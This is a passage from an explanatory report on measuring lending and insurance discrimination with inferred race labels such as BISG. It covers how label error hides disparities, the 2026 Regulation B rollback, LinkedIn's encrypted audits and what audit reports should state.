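| 2% | 0.13 | 6.2 times as many |

In the last row, a lender that approved 60% of A applicants and only 8% of B applicants would just pass.

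Errors related to the outcome can also make a passing lender fail. Suppose B is again 20% of applicants and the lender approves 49% of B and 60% of A, a ratio of 0.82. If the lender approves 44% of the B applicants the label identifies and 64% of those the label misses, the ratio between the labelled groups is 0.79.

### Who audits without recorded race

In the United States, insurers, online platforms and lenders outside the mortgage market often have to infer race. For lenders, the legal reasons to run an audit changed in 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. Regulation B used to cover disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group without a sufficient business justification, even if no one intended the harm.

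On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to its spring 2026 report to Congress, which Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) summarizes.

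The rule does not settle what the statute requires. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have consistently read the statute to prohibit disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organizations sued over the rule in the District of Columbia on May 27, 2026. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). At the end of October, Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the litigation as ongoing.

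Some state insurance regulators have moved toward more testing. Colorado's regulator released a draft rule for life insurance in September 2023, and Xin and colleagues still described it as a draft in March 2026. Each year, insurers would infer race with BIFSG, then regress approvals and premiums on the inferred race, with controls for policy type, policy amount, age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap above a set size would trigger closer tests of the data behind it.

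Label errors affect both conditions. If the size threshold for approvals were 5 points, the shrinkage in the loan example would make true gaps of up to 6.9 points measure below it. Errors in recorded tobacco use cause no under-adjustment if the insurer sets prices from that record, just as errors in the recorded test score caused none when the employer set pay from that score.

In June 2024, a trade group for life insurers proposed a looser version of Colorado's test that would look only for gaps that the insurer's model output does not explain. The looser test could introduce included-variable bias, which would hide any disparity that the model itself created.

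New York's insurance regulator gives insurers more freedom to choose a method. Its July 2024 circular encourages testing and lets them infer group membership using "accepted statistical methodologies", but does not prescribe one. An insurer could therefore choose among labels, weighting and regression.

Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Providers still have to obtain the data. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, point out that European countries differ in how they define ethnicity and in which distinctions matter, such as migration status, religion, or Roma or African descent. An auditor there may have to decide which construct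 to measure before looking for a label.

### How lenders test in practice

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about fair lending programs in the United States. Many described BISG as the industry standard, largely because the CFPB had published a paper in 2014 showing how to use it. One vendor said, "it's not perfect, but we can all coalesce around [it]." The interviews did not include small lenders or state regulators and took place before the 2026 rule.

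Firms calculated adverse impact ratios and similar measures but had no agreed threshold for acting on them. When a model showed a disparity, many firms searched for an alternative that performed about as well with less disparity. Business managers usually decided whether to adopt the alternative, and many would accept almost no loss of performance. When label error understates the disparity, the case for the alternative looks weaker than it is.

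Label errors can also distort the search for a less discriminatory model. A few interviewees described firms that build thousands of candidate models and, among those that perform nearly as well as the best, choose the one with the least disparity. With a noisy label, this search favors models that approve A members wrongly labelled B, and approving B members whom the label misses counts against a model. The chosen model's measured disparity will therefore tend to be smaller than its true disparity, and a second audit with the same label would not reveal the problem.

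One lawyer's firm checked whether a model's predicted default rates differed more between groups than past default rates had. Label errors may affect this comparison less. If the firm uses the same label for similar borrowers and the errors are nondifferential, both gaps shrink by the same factor, so the larger gap is still larger.

Many firms keep race data away from the people who build models, because they fear that using it in development would count as disparate treatment. At some firms, the builders cannot see the test results either. One engineer described modelers who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. This separation also makes it harder to discover that a feature in the model is related to errors in the race labels, because one team knows the features and the other has the labels.

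### Encrypted measurement at LinkedIn

LinkedIn separates race data from model data more strictly. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race in a voluntary survey, so the company combines those reports with BISG probabilities. One team holds the race data and another holds the results of the model under test. They exchange encrypted records, decrypt only aggregate figures such as group averages, and then delete the data about individuals.

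LinkedIn also adds errors on purpose. Before each measurement, it randomly changes 5.26% of the self-reports to another of six racial categories, so that no one can be certain what a member reported. For a group that makes up 1% of respondents, this rate implies that about half of the reports of membership are false after the changes. LinkedIn knows the rate exactly and could correct for it, but it has no such figure for the errors in BISG.

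Osoba and colleagues report tests of two systems. They found no significant evidence that the first, which ranks members, ranked those from historically marginalized groups too low. They found no significant difference in quality between racial groups in the second, which recommends items.

These results are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they appear. LinkedIn weights members by their race probabilities, which usually shrinks the estimated gap, and Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members with uncertain probabilities pull estimates toward zero. Their confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in BISG. Osoba and colleagues also generally count a difference as significant only if the groups' intervals do not overlap. For two equally precise estimates, this requires a difference about 40% larger than an ordinary significance test does.

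Osoba and colleagues checked the encrypted calculation on simulated data, and it reproduced the intended values to within 0.0003. This shows that the encryption preserves the arithmetic. But they generated the race probabilities independently of the outcomes, so the check does not show whether the race measure would reveal a real disparity.

### A fintech lender's loan prices

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that an online lending platform made in 2019. They compared profits instead of prices. If loans to one group are consistently more profitable, the lender is probably charging that group too much for its level of risk. The comparison uses no regression controls, so it avoids under-adjustment, but it still requires data on who belongs to each group.

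The platform inferred race with BISG and gender from first names. Weighting by the inferred probabilities, Coots and colleagues estimated an annual return of 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The return was 8.3% for men and 9.1% for women. They concluded that the platform's model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women, so Black borrowers and men got relatively favorable prices.

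The direction of the racial difference is probably right if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose loans to Black borrowers appear 0.8 points less profitable than other loans, and the probabilities explain half the variation in who is Black. By the weighting formula, the true gap would be zero only if Black borrowers were 1.6 points more profitable than other borrowers with the same probability of being Black. A 1.6-point difference would be larger than any difference between racial groups in the estimates above.

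The size of the gap is much less certain. Coots and colleagues note that using inferred race may have made their estimates too small. They repeated the analysis with each borrower's most likely race and gender and got similar results. But those labels come from the same probabilities, so this check cannot reveal errors that both methods share. The platform also could not infer race for 14.6% of borrowers or gender for 17.0%.

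The explanation Coots and colleagues propose depends more heavily on the proxies. They built their own risk model from the platform's data and showed that adding race and gender made its predictions accurate for every group. But they used the same inferred race as an input to the model and to check its predictions, so the model was accurate for groups as BISG defines them and may not be for groups defined by self-reported race. They also point out that using race this way to set loan terms would be illegal.

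### Better data or better reporting

Self-reports measure the right construct for most tests of disparate impact, but voluntary surveys reach few people. LinkedIn tried to adjust its survey for differences between members who answered and those who did not. The adjustment got the direction of the estimates right but not their size.

Lenders have little incentive to collect better data. Black and colleagues observe that outside mortgage lending, lenders may ask borrowers about race, but the law then requires them to test for discrimination. Because regulators accept BISG, lenders can avoid asking. More recorded data may come from small-business lending, where a federal law requires lenders to collect information about minority-owned and women-owned firms. Lenders must comply by January 1, 2028, according to KPMG.

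However, an auditor does not need to know everyone's race, because a random validation sample can correct the estimate. The auditor could focus on getting a high response rate from a thousand people, which would do more to remove bias than a survey of every customer that only 6% answered.

A trusted third party could hold the race data and return only group results. Xin and colleagues point to a 2023 proposal of this kind from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The insurer would learn about disparities without learning any customer's race. The arrangement improves accuracy only if the third party has better data, such as self-reports it can link to the insurer's records, because a third party that ran BISG would reproduce the same errors.

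The main objection to both remedies is that race data can harm the people they are meant to protect. Someone might identify individuals from the results, or a company might collect data for an audit and later use them for something else. Osoba and colleagues warn that these risks grow as a company collects more data and keeps them longer. But they argue that biases would go undetected without measurement, and that a company can reduce the risks by encrypting the data, deleting them after each test and not reporting results for very small groups.

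With those protections in place, testing LinkedIn's system took at least ten times as much effort as testing a similar system run by one team. Encryption also hides the individual records that an auditor would need to investigate an odd result. A small validation sample needs fewer such protections because it puts fewer people at risk.

Proxies still raise the privacy problem, even though auditors don't have to ask anyone about race. But auditors can use them now, at low cost, for almost every customer. Xin and colleagues recommend treating a proxy-based test as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. That is reasonable for deciding where to look more closely, as long as the inquiry doesn't end when a lender passes. A regulator that orders compensation needs stronger evidence, because the payment depends on the size of the gap as well as its direction.

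### What an audit report should state

An audit report should name both the construct, such as self-identified race or race as a loan officer perceives it, and the label used as a proxy for it. It should also explain how the auditor used any probabilities.

Auditors should report the label's sensitivity and positive predictive value for each group, not just its overall accuracy. They should also state where the error rates come from and whether these rates differ between approved and refused applicants. If they don't know, they should say so.

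For an adjusted gap, readers need to know how reliable the main controls are within groups. An auditor who has no estimate can instead report the reliability at which the gap would disappear. In the earlier pay example, the false $1,500 gap would disappear at a reliability of 0.7, so a reader who knew the test score was about that reliable would see that noise could explain the whole gap.

The report should then give a corrected estimate or a range beside the uncorrected one. In the four-fifths example, the uncorrected ratio was 0.815. Suppose the auditor knows only that the label's sensitivity is between 70% and 80% and its specificity between 93% and 97%. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the true ratio is between 0.71 and 0.78, ignoring sampling error. Even if the auditor knew the error rates exactly, a sample of 10,000 applications would give a 95% confidence interval from about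 0.70 to 0.81 around the corrected ratio of 0.75. The lender probably fails the four-fifths rule, although its uncorrected ratio is above 0.8.
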